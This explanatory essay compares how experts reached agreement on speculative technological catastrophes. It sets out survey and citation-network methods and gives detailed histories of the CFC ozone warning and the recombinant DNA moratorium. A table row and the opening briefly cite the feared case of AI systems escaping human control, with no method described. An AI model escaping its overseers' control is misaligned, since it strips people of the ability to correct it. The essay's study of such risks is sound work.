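# Why experts agree about some speculative technological catastrophes and not others

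## What would it mean for experts to agree about a disaster that has not happened?

Mirror organisms are hypothetical living things whose molecules are all mirror images of those in known life. Biologists who have looked at them largely agree that nobody should build one. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have had far longer to consider whether machines could take control from people, a possibility Alan Turing raised in 1951. Yet experts' estimates of the odds of catastrophe still differ by a factor of nearly a hundred.

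A speculative catastrophic risk is a possible disaster of very large scale that people warned of on theoretical grounds before anyone had observed an instance. "Speculative" describes the evidence at the time of the warning, so a speculative warning can still be correct. The 1974 warning that gases from spray cans would damage the ozone layer was speculative, and it turned out to be right.

Experts can count past house fires or plane crashes, but for a speculative catastrophe they have to judge an argument, and sometimes no safe experiment could settle it. During the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the whole atmosphere. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, an essay from late 2023, they had to rely on theory and calculation because a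 bad result would have killed everyone. Accounts of the risk differ. Arthur Compton, who led one of the project's laboratories, reportedly would have stopped if the calculated chance had been above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led its theoretical division, later insisted that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was impossible.

### Four objects of agreement

Experts can agree about a disaster that has not happened in at least four ways. They can agree that a technology could cause the catastrophe, whatever the odds. They can agree on roughly how probable it is, though for AI the estimates that AI Impacts collected range from about 1% to near certainty. They can also agree on what governments, funders or scientists should permit, restrict or ban, and on who should make that decision.

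Experts can agree about a danger and still disagree about how to respond to it. In the dispute over gain-of-function research, which here means experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly, hardly anyone denies that an enhanced flu virus could start a pandemic if it escaped. Yet hundreds of scientists, including Nobel laureates, have signed petitions for and against limits on the work.

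Experts can also agree to recommend caution about a disaster they think unlikely. In 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to agree to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Berg said in 2015 that the members had thought the experiments probably carried "little or no risk", but that nobody could say the risk was zero.

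Physicists have even accepted the same estimate of a risk and disagreed about whether the risk was acceptable. Before an American particle collider began operating in 2000, one group calculated that its chance of destroying the Earth was at most two in a hundred million, and described this as a safe bound. The physicist Adrian Kent multiplied the bound by the roughly six billion people then alive to get 120 expected deaths, and pointed out that no one would allow an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. His own limit was one in a quadrillion per year. He also wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate over such limits, which is a view about who should decide rather than about physics.

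### Surveys, signatures and panels

Expert consensus means agreement on a stated claim by a large majority of the people competent to judge it. The claim needs to be stated because experts who seem to disagree are often judging different claims. Few studies have tried to quantify disagreement in the scientific literature, partly because it is hard to define and measure, according to *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*.

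Experts can be surveyed, but their answers depend on how the questions are worded. Coda Story reported that when the philosopher Peter Vickers ran a trial survey asking academics whether grass is green, some argued that colour is an objective property of grass and others that only light of a certain wavelength exists, and the data were nearly worthless. In the survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts cited, the median chance given for an outcome as bad as human extinction ranged from 5% to 10% depending on how the question was framed. Someone also has to decide which experts to survey, and when a risk spans several fields, that choice may determine the result.

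Signed statements avoid the wording problem, since everyone signs the same text, but they don't show what share of the field signed. Five hundred signatures could come from nearly all of a small field or a small fraction of a large one, and those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been indifferent or been too busy. People also don't sign independently. Light (2022) describes two ways in which sides form in scientific debates, around what scientists specialise in and around who informs whom. Edelmann, Moody and Light (2017) considered both in *Disparate foundations of scientists’ policy positions on contentious biomedical research*, a study of the petitions on pandemic pathogens. They used 19,257 papers by the participants to reconstruct who had collaborated with whom and who worked on what, which a list of names doesn't show.

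Assessment panels let experts argue before they take a position. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the procedure of the best-known one, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, sexes, institutions and disciplines. The authors then meet repeatedly and seek reasoned agreement without voting. If they can't agree, they use standard terms tied to likelihood scales and may describe rival interpretations. Bommasani knew of no established process like this for AI policy, though the paper predates the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

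A panel can mislead by hiding its members' disagreements. The philosopher Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, discusses a 1956 report on atomic radiation from the US National Academy of Sciences. The geneticists who drafted it concealed serious disagreements about safe doses because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty. Miller treats consensus as joint acceptance, in which members let a claim stand as the group's position whatever each of them privately believes. On that view, panels show what members accept as a group, while surveys show what they believe individually. Berg's committee, which was cautious in public and relaxed in private, would have seemed more worried as a panel than in a survey.

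### Reading agreement from citations

The last method infers agreement from citations, without surveying experts. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, reasoned that as scientists come to treat a claim as fact, divisions within its literature have less effect on who cites whom. The clearest account of the procedure is in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (adams and Light, 2015), which adapted it to research on the children of same-sex couples. The procedure runs as follows.

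1. The analyst chooses a claim and gathers the papers that bear on it with a keyword search. For the claim that sunlight causes cancer, the search combined words for sun and tanning with words for tumours.
2. A link joins two papers whenever one cites the other.
3. The analyst cuts the literature into overlapping time windows. The typical age of the papers that authors were citing at the time sets the width of each window.
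4. In each window an algorithm sorts the papers into communities, groups whose members cite one another much more than they cite outsiders.
5. The analyst computes the modularity of the network, a score for how strongly it divides. For each community, take the share of all links that fall inside it and subtract the square of its share of all link-ends; then add up the results.
6. Because modularity varies with the size of the network, the analyst scales it by the logarithm of the number of papers.
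7. The analyst plots the scores over time. A fall to a low level that lasts indicates consensus.

Suppose a literature consists of two equal camps that never cite each other. Each camp contains half the links and half the link-ends, so it contributes 1/2 − (1/2)² = 1/4, and the modularity is 0.5. If papers cite across the divide as readily as within it, only a quarter of the links fall within each camp, and the modularity drops to zero.

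adams and Light applied this to 19,430 publications. Modularity was high until the mid-1980s, fell steeply for about ten years and then stayed low. The curve shows that researchers converged without showing what they converged on, so adams and Light also read the most-cited tenth of the papers from selected periods. The later ones mostly found no differences between these children and others. The date of convergence was less firm than the fact of it: when they restricted the network to papers close to the references in court briefs and a paediatricians' statement, the drop came later.

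The shape of the curve also shows how a field is dealing with its questions. *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman, 2012) uses "spiral" for a field that settles one question and moves quickly to new ones, as climate research did. A "cyclical" field stays stuck on old questions, as smoking research did in the 1950s, and a "flat" field is answering irrelevant attacks from outside, as in research on autism and vaccines.

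Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, objected that the method counts a hostile citation as a friendly link, and that even a small proportion of hostile citations changes the communities. They also argued that the communities are specialised subfields, whose members ignore other subfields without disagreeing with them. Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood what the communities were for, and that sorting citations into friendly and hostile would bring back the expert judgement they had set out to avoid. This is a fair defence of the method's neutrality but a weaker one of its accuracy, which a later result makes more doubtful. Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida (2026), in *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas*, used a related network, which links two papers when a third cites both,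 and found that modularity also falls when a new research area forms. One of their three cases was superstring theory in the mid-1980s, which physicists gathered around but have never agreed describes the world.

The method is also hard to apply to speculative catastrophes because it needs a large literature. When adams and Light used it, they left out papers from before 1970 because the small numbers made the scores fluctuate widely. A warning only a few years old, such as the one about mirror organisms, has few papers to analyze.

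### When agreement counts as evidence

Even a perfect measurement of expert agreement would not show whether the agreement is good evidence, because experts can agree when they share a bias, a rival or a source of funding. Miller proposes that a consensus is probably based on knowledge when knowledge explains it better than luck, misleading circumstances or a wish to speak with one voice. Miller gives three conditions that must all hold, though each can hold to a greater or lesser degree. "Social calibration" means that the parties share basic terms and standards of evidence, so they are agreeing about the same thing. "Apparent consilience of evidence" means that varied lines of evidence all seem to point the same way. "Social diversity" means that the people who agree differ in such things as funding, employer, country and sex.

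Diversity matters even when the evidence already converges. Miller imagines a consensus, supported by several kinds of studies, that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. If it emerged that tobacco companies had paid for all the studies, the evidence would look the same, but knowledge would no longer be the best explanation of the agreement. Even unrelated pressures can lead experts to the same wrong conclusion. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, when the cause was bacteria. One eminent author's paper, the accepted physiology of the stomach and the drug companies' interest in selling antacids all happened to favour the acid explanation.

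One objection to the diversity condition is that it is too strict, because science produced good theories for centuries while excluding women and most of the world. Miller answers that some of those theories were less secure than they seemed, and cites biologists who overlooked the active role of the egg in fertilisation. That is persuasive for subjects like fertilisation, but it is harder to see what a more diverse profession would have changed in the chemistry of chlorine. For warnings about a technology, diversity of funding and employer probably matters most. The consilience condition may be harder to meet than the diversity condition for a kind of disaster that has never happened, because the evidence consists of models, analogies and laboratory findings about single steps, which can all depend on the same untested premise.

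Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, argues that a scientific claim is safe from being overturned if at least 95% of scientists in the field would call it a scientific fact, provided that the field is large, international and diverse. Vickers argues that no claim that met this standard has ever been overturned.

Critics have asked how diverse experts must be for their agreement to count. Nineteenth-century physicists were close to unanimous about classical physics, parts of which proved false, but Vickers excludes this case because they were a few wealthy white men from a handful of Western countries. In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, he argues that his standard is meant to be sufficient, not necessary, so he may set it as high as he likes. But if the standard can be raised after a failure, no failure can count against it. Vickers also suggests calibrating it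 on facts that we can check in other ways, such as the drift of continents, which satellites now measure, but we have no such check for a disaster that has not happened.

The 95% threshold is therefore more useful for judging the individual claims in a warning than the warning as a whole. Claims like "chlorine destroys ozone" can reach it, but a forecast of catastrophe seldom will. A forecast's failure to reach the threshold proves little, and Vickers accepts that a government short of time may have to act on the current best bet.

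### Six warnings and five possible explanations

The six cases below run from near-complete agreement to open dispute.

| Case | Feared harm | First prominent warning | How things stand now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion by CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, stable gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators) | Chlorine from the gases thins the ozone layer, and more ultraviolet light causes cancers and damages crops | 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland | Scientists regard the danger as fact; a 1987 treaty phased the gases out, and the layer is slowly recovering |
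| Recombinant DNA | Altered bacteria escape and spread disease | 1973–1974, letters from biologists, including Berg's committee | The work is routine, and regulators have relaxed many of the early rules, as AI Impacts recounts |
| Mirror organisms | Mirror bacteria evade immune systems and spread unchecked | December 2024, 38 scientists in the journal *Science* | Nobody has made one; support for never doing so is wide, but scientists dispute which earlier steps to allow |
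| Gain-of-function research | An enhanced pathogen escapes and starts a pandemic | 2011–2012, after experiments that let bird flu spread between ferrets | Experts remain split on which experiments to permit |
| Solar geoengineering (cooling the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight away) | Rainfall shifts, or temperatures jump if the cooling suddenly stops | 2008, the climate scientist Alan Robock | No government has deployed it at scale; scientists dispute even how much to research it |
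| Artificial intelligence | Systems more capable than people escape human control | 1951, Turing | Experts remain far apart on the odds; AI Impacts found no agreed method for calculating them |

A driver is a feature of a case that someone has proposed as a cause of agreement or dispute. Five are under consideration, and the same one need not explain all four kinds of agreement. For example, a feature that convinces people of a danger may not help them agree on what to do about it.

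Economic stakes are the money, jobs and careers that depend on the technology going ahead. Mechanistic clarity is how far the path to harm splits into steps that experts can check one by one using existing knowledge. Visible harm is damage, or an early sign of it, that people can observe before the full catastrophe. Field insularity is how far a risk is judged only by people who share the same training, funding source or social circle. The remaining candidate is support from uninvolved experts, who are competent to judge part of the argument and gain or lose nothing by the verdict.

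## How did scientists come to agree that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer?

Scientists accepted the warning about CFCs in stages, over about fourteen years. They agreed on the chemistry first, but kept revising their estimates of how much ozone CFCs would destroy. They observed ozone loss only later, in a place and at a speed that no forecast had predicted.

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light. It consists of ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, spread thinly through the atmosphere, mostly between about 15 and 35 kilometres above the ground. In the early 1970s, factories made about 0.8 million tonnes a year of the two most common CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12. Molina and Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know where the gases ended up.

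### The argument of 1974

Other researchers had already measured both gases throughout the lower atmosphere, in amounts roughly equal to everything industry had ever made. Evidently nothing near the ground was removing them quickly. Molina and Rowland ruled out the usual ways air loses a gas. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain doesn't wash them out. They hardly react with hydroxyl (OH), the fragment of a water molecule that breaks down methane and many pollutants. They also don't absorb the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere, so it doesn't break them apart.

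That left the stratosphere. Between about 20 and 40 kilometres up, CFCs meet ultraviolet light of much shorter wavelength, which splits off a chlorine atom. The free atom then destroys ozone in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Adding the two lines cancels the chlorine and leaves O₃ + O → 2 O₂. Chlorine is therefore a catalyst. It comes out of each round unchanged, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

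The cycle is interrupted when a chlorine atom pulls a hydrogen atom off methane and becomes hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone. Hydroxyl can then react with the hydrogen chloride and release the chlorine. The damage therefore depends on how much hydroxyl the stratosphere contains, which Molina and Rowland admitted they knew only roughly.

In 1974 the air held about five years' worth of CFC production, and Molina and Rowland calculated that a molecule would last between 40 and 150 years. Under constant emissions, a gas builds up until yearly losses equal yearly emissions. The air then holds as many years' worth of emissions as the molecule's lifetime in years, which for CFCs meant between 40 and 150 instead of five. They therefore forecast that concentrations would reach 10 to 30 times the 1974 level. A modest cut would have achieved little, because to hold the gases at their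 1974 level, industry could have emitted only what sunlight destroyed each year, which was between 3% and 13% of production.

At first they gave no percentage for the ozone loss, but they said that at steady state the two gases would release about as many chlorine atoms as the number of nitric oxide molecules expected from a fleet of high-flying aircraft. Other researchers had estimated that such a fleet would remove 6% of the ozone. According to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical account, the pair later predicted a loss of 7% to 13% over a century.

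Much of this was familiar to atmospheric chemists, who had spent several years arguing about supersonic aircraft and knew that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone by a similar cycle. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had worked out the chlorine cycle independently, in a 1974 paper that Rowland's *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987) lists beside his own. Scientists tested other steps with balloon-borne instruments. By 1976 these had shown that CFC concentrations fell with height much as predicted, and had detected chlorine monoxide (ClO), the intermediate in the cycle.

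Molina and Rowland's analysis had one large gap, because it considered only reactions between gases. They wrote that essentially nothing was known about how chlorine might react on particles in the stratosphere.

### Forecasts that would not settle

The US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, released two reports on 13 September 1976. *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* (1977) explains that a panel wrote one on the chemistry, and its parent committee wrote the other on the environmental effects. The scientists agreed on the danger, and the committee thought that some regulation would almost certainly become necessary, but it advised waiting up to two years for better measurements. Newspapers emphasized different parts of this advice. One leading newspaper reported that the scientists backed curbs on aerosols, and another that they opposed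 a ban.

Over the next eight years the academy published four different estimates of the eventual loss if emissions continued.

| Academy report | Eventual ozone loss | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% (range 2–20%) | Modellers added chlorine nitrate, a compound that stores chlorine harmlessly |
| 1979 | 16.5% (range 5–28%) | New measurements implied more hydroxyl, which frees chlorine |
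| 1982 | 5–9% | New measurements implied less hydroxyl |
| 1984 | 2–4% | Chemists revised the reaction rates again |

Rowland and Molina helped make the first correction, which weakened their own forecast. In 1976 they showed that chlorine nitrate, which forms when chlorine monoxide meets nitrogen dioxide, lasted longer than chemists had assumed and so kept more chlorine from destroying ozone. The rise in 1979 was due in large part to a laboratory measurement of the reaction between nitric oxide and a relative of hydroxyl. This reaction, which produces hydroxyl, turned out to be dozens of times faster than the accepted value. By 1982 other measurements had shown that hydroxyl also disappears faster than the models had assumed, so chlorine stays bound in hydrogen chloride for more of the time.

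Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, contrasted the academy's doubled estimate with a British government report that described such estimates as being of doubtful significance. A committee of UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, had both countries' reports when it met in Paris in November 1979. In 1984, The Christian Science Monitor's *Ozone less endangered* reported the second consecutive reduction in estimated ozone depletion.

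The British doubts look justified in one respect. The 1984 estimate lies entirely outside the academy's 1979 range, which was meant to have a 95 percent chance of including the true value. The panel had allowed for errors in the known reactions, but it had no way to account for factors that hadn't yet been discovered.

Reason went further and used the swings to argue against the warning as a whole, pointing out that by 1984 the academy thought total ozone might even increase. The academy did think so, but the possible increase came from adding other gases to the calculation. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere and slows the reactions that destroy ozone, and methane ties up chlorine. CFCs alone still reduced ozone in all four of the academy's estimates, though the size of the reduction varied by a factor of about five.

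The size of the predicted loss still mattered for policy. The Los Angeles Times (1986) cited an academy estimate that each 1% loss of ozone would cause an additional 12,000 to 30,000 cases of skin cancer. If that relation held at every level, the 1979 forecast implied roughly 200,000 to 500,000 extra cases and the 1984 forecast between 24,000 and 120,000, so a government could reasonably have treated them as different problems.

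Scientists also had reasons to stay concerned. In 1984 Michael Prather, Michael McElroy and Steven Wofsy calculated that if chlorine became as plentiful as the nitrogen compounds that limit its effect on ozone, the chemistry of the lower stratosphere could change abruptly and ozone could fall by more than 15%.

### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from Halley Bay, where the survey had recorded ozone since the 1950s. In the 1960s a normal October reading there was about 300 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone three millimetres thick. By October 1984 readings had fallen by about 40%. The loss was so much larger than any the models had produced that the team at first suspected the instrument and held the results back. Satellite data then confirmed the loss over an area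 about the size of the United States.

Farman and his colleagues blamed chlorine because spring ozone had fallen as CFCs rose, but the reactions they proposed could not destroy ozone fast enough. Known chemistry seemed to rule out their idea, because the second reaction of the 1974 cycle needs a free oxygen atom and there are few of these at the altitude of the hole. Within about a year, scientists had proposed three competing explanations, each with a prediction about the air inside the hole.

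Some meteorologists thought a change in the winds had displaced the ozone, not destroyed it. They argued that when sunlight returned in spring, air poor in ozone rose from below and pushed the richer air aside. If they were right, the rising air should have carried plenty of nitrous oxide, a gas that comes from the ground.

A second group attributed the ozone hole to the Sun. Solar activity had peaked around 1980 and could have created extra nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which would then have sunk over the pole and destroyed ozone. If they were right, the hole should be rich in nitrogen oxides and should close as solar activity declined.

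The chemists' explanation filled the gap that Molina and Rowland had left in 1974. Susan Solomon, Rolando Garcia, Rowland and Donald Wuebbles proposed in 1986 that the reactions took place on the icy clouds that form in the extreme cold of the polar winter. On the surface of the cloud particles, the two compounds that normally store chlorine react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas escapes, but the nitric acid stays in the ice, which keeps its nitrogen from binding the chlorine again. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas into atoms. Luisa Molina and Mario Molina then showed how the destruction could continue without free oxygen atoms. Two molecules of chlorine monoxide join together, sunlight breaks the pair apart, and both chlorine atoms destroy more ozone. If this was right, the hole should contain very little nitrogen oxide and a great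 deal of chlorine monoxide.

Solomon led an expedition to Antarctica in the spring of 1986. Her colleagues detected raised levels of chlorine monoxide and low levels of nitrogen dioxide from the ground. These findings were strong evidence against the solar theory, but they did not convince supporters of the wind theory. Nobody had yet taken measurements inside the hole at the altitude where the ozone was disappearing.

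### The flights of 1987

In August and September 1987, NASA flew two aircraft into the ozone hole from Punta Arenas in southern Chile. One was a converted spy plane that could reach an altitude of about 18 kilometres. It carried one instrument that measured ozone and another, built by James Anderson's group at Harvard, that measured chlorine monoxide every few seconds.

On the flight of 23 August, chlorine monoxide rose sharply as the plane crossed into the polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica, but ozone inside was still close to normal. By 16 September, after several weeks of returning sunlight, chlorine monoxide was at least a hundred times its usual level, and more than half the ozone at that height was gone. Near the edge of the vortex, even small rises in chlorine monoxide coincided with dips in ozone.

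The order of events matters more than the correlation. Chlorine monoxide appeared first, and ozone declined over the following weeks. If winds had carried in air that already had much chlorine monoxide and little ozone, the two should have appeared together. The aircraft also measured little nitrous oxide inside the vortex, which meant that the air had sunk from above, and little nitrogen oxide. These findings contradicted the two rival theories, one of which predicted rising air and the other abundant nitrogen oxide. Anderson's group later calculated the ozone loss from the measured chlorine monoxide and laboratory reaction rates, and the result agreed reasonably well with the observed loss.

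The meteorologists had been partly right, since the clouds need the cold that the vortex maintains, but they had been wrong about what removed the ozone.

Scientists still had to find out whether ozone was also declining where most people live. Any such loss would be only a few per cent, hidden in much larger natural swings. *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (Rowland, 2006) shows how ozone varies with season and latitude, using records from Leningrad to southern Australia. NASA organised more than a hundred scientists into the Ozone Trends Panel, which rechecked the records station by station and analysed the months separately. In March 1988 the panel announced that, after allowing for known natural cycles, ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7% to 3% between 1969 and 1986, with larger losses in winter. It also judged that the evidence strongly indicated man-made chlorine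 was the main cause of the Antarctic hole. Within days DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them.

A few critics continued to disagree into the 1990s, and some argued that volcanoes supplied the chlorine. Satellite measurements of hydrogen fluoride in the stratosphere weakened the volcano argument, because CFCs release fluorine as well as chlorine and no natural source could account for the amount. In 1995 Molina and Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen, who had worked on the nitrogen cycle.

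### Did the treaty come before the science?

Governments acted before these results were in. The United States banned most uses of CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, when the academy's estimate of ozone loss was 7.5% and nobody had observed any. In March 1985, two months before the Halley Bay paper, governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts. They adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, the same day as the flight that recorded the clearest match between chlorine monoxide and missing ozone. NASA released its first findings two weeks later. The protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

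Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, emphasized this timing in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). He wrote that the treaty imposed real costs to prevent dangers that were based on theory rather than firm data, and that the negotiators had left the ozone hole out of their deliberations because nobody could yet explain it.

By about 1976, a decade before the treaty, most atmospheric chemists accepted that CFCs release chlorine in the stratosphere and that chlorine destroys ozone. But the treaty came before they agreed on the size of the loss, the cause of the hole, or whether ozone was already declining outside Antarctica. Benedick's claim that the treaty preceded scientific agreement is correct for those three questions but misleading as a general statement.

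The hole probably had some influence on the negotiators even though they left it out of their calculations, since every delegate had read about it. The later evidence seems to have mattered a good deal, because in London in 1990 the same governments replaced the halving with a complete phase-out by 2000.

### Three accounts of how the experts mattered

In *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas argues that scientists played the leading role. He applies his idea of an "epistemic community", a network of specialists who share values, standards of evidence, a policy goal and beliefs about causes. For ozone, the network linked atmospheric scientists with officials in the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the State Department and UNEP. Its members advised governments, took government posts and persuaded colleagues abroad. Haas argues that countries moved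 towards strict controls where the network had good access to decision-makers, as in the United States, and lagged where it didn't.

Karen Litfin doubts that the scientists were so united or so active. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994) she observes that many of them avoided recommending any policy, and that people on both sides cited the same findings. In her account, the influential figures were "knowledge brokers", often middle-ranking officials who chose how to present the science. Her best example is the EPA's use of chlorine loading, the total amount of chlorine in the atmosphere. This shifted the argument away from forecasts of ozone loss, which experts disputed and which had risen and fallen for a decade, to how far emissions had to fall to stop chlorine from rising. Anyone could calculate that figure, and experts didn't dispute the EPA's answer of about 85%. The calculation resembles the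 one that follows from Molina and Rowland's figures, and it doesn't involve hydroxyl.

Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that little happened between 1978 and 1985, even though the same scientists were making largely the same case, because governments lacked an assessment that all of them would accept. National reports had disagreed, as the American and British ones did in 1979, and each delegation could quote its own. In 1986 NASA, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), UNEP and several other bodies published a joint international assessment by about 150 scientists. It showed that concentrations of the two main CFCs had nearly doubled in ten years and that continued growth would cause serious ozone losses. Parson holds that this assessment stopped delegations from disputing the basic science in the negotiations. Later panels of engineers, many from the industries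 concerned, did something similar for the question of substitutes.

The falling forecasts are a problem for a simple version of Haas's account. If scientists' beliefs had driven policy directly, American pressure for controls should have eased after 1984, but it grew. Haas can answer that the network agreed on the mechanism and the case for caution, whatever the latest forecast. But it had also agreed on both in 1979, when there was no treaty. Parson explains the timing better, and Litfin explains how officials argued for deep cuts while the models were still unreliable. None of the three can fully separate the effect of the 1986 assessment from that of the ozone hole, which became news the year before.

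### The state of the layer now

Every country has ratified the protocol, and the Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that its members had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Concentrations in the air fall much more slowly because the molecules last so long. Steinbrecht (2026) dates the start of the decline to about 2000 and estimates that full recovery is a few decades away.

WMO and UNEP sponsor a joint scientific assessment of ozone depletion every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* summarises the 2022 edition, which projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The executive summary of the next edition is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and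 Atmospheric Administration's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, with a peak ozone deficit more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and reported that the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine had been at its 2000 levels.

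The ozone layer may recover later than projected. The protocol exempts CFCs and similar gases that factories use up in making other chemicals, because its drafters assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these leaks are delaying recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the leaks and space debris could delay full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

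## Why did biologists restrict recombinant DNA work and then decide it was mostly safe?

Atmospheric scientists found more ozone loss than they had predicted, but molecular biologists had the opposite experience with recombinant DNA. In 1974 they asked one another to stop certain experiments, and by 1980 most of them thought the precautions had been excessive. They changed their minds less than this suggests, because they had agreed only that nobody knew enough to rule out a disaster, not that one was likely.

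### The experiment Berg stopped

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His group wanted to join the virus's DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and can pass to one another. Janet Mertz, a graduate student, planned to put the combined molecule into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), so the bacteria would copy the viral genes as they multiplied. *E. coli* is the standard laboratory bacterium, and it also lives in the human gut.

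Mertz described the plan that June on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". For the experiment to spread cancer, though, the bacteria had to escape, settle in someone's intestines and pass to other people. The viral genes then had to work in human cells, and SV40 had to be able to cause cancer in humans. Biologists had some evidence on the last step, because early batches of polio vaccine had contained SV40 and several million people had received them without any apparent change in cancer rates.

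According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Berg at first saw no real danger. He suspended the work that winter because he could not be certain it was safe. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says Berg never intended to put the molecules into bacteria, but Yi and Fredrickson both describe that as the plan. In 1972 Mertz found a much easier way to join DNA from different sources. She used it to make the SV40 hybrids and then destroyed them in a steriliser. Berg tested his staff's blood and found that everyone had antibodies to SV40. Nobody was ill, but the virus had evidently been getting past the laboratory's precautions.

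### The letter of 1974

At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described an experiment in which he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the result into *E. coli*. The method worked on DNA from almost any source. Attendees voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy gave the task to Berg.

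His committee published its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), in the journal *Science* on 26 July. Eleven scientists signed it, among them Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. They pointed out that *E. coli* exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so new DNA might spread widely with unpredictable effects. They asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment:

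- making new plasmids that might give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses

They also urged care with animal DNA in general, because much of it contains sequences that also occur in tumour viruses. They wrote that they based their concern on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, including some who thought it unnecessary.

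The letter contains no estimate of the odds. Berg's 2015 remark that the committee had privately seen little danger is consistent with a 2007 remark, quoted by AI Impacts, that its members had "overestimated the risks" but had no data. He made both remarks knowing how things had turned out. In January 1973, at a meeting on tumour viruses, Berg had said that failing to define the hazards would be "to play Russian roulette" with other people's welfare as well as scientists' own. He may have been more worried then than he later remembered, or he may have chosen a strong image to win support for caution.

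### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg had finalized the list of scientists, nearly all of whom were leading molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists also attended. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, reminded participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

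Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for much of the controversy, describes the arguments in detail. One panel proposed elaborate precautions for work with plasmids. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little. Anderson and a colleague also presented evidence that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* used in most laboratories, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Watson called for ending the moratorium without adopting the panel's restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in the six months since he had helped to start the moratorium.

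A panel that included Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, recommended that most work with animal viruses go ahead under existing safety rules for tumour viruses. Lewis, the only dissenter, wrote a minority report asking scientists to wait until they had developed safer plasmids and viruses to carry the DNA.

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, helped break the deadlock. He asked whether anyone believed the work carried no hazard at all, then led a session on "biological containment", which meant designing bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. People who disagreed about the danger could agree on this because it would limit any harm.

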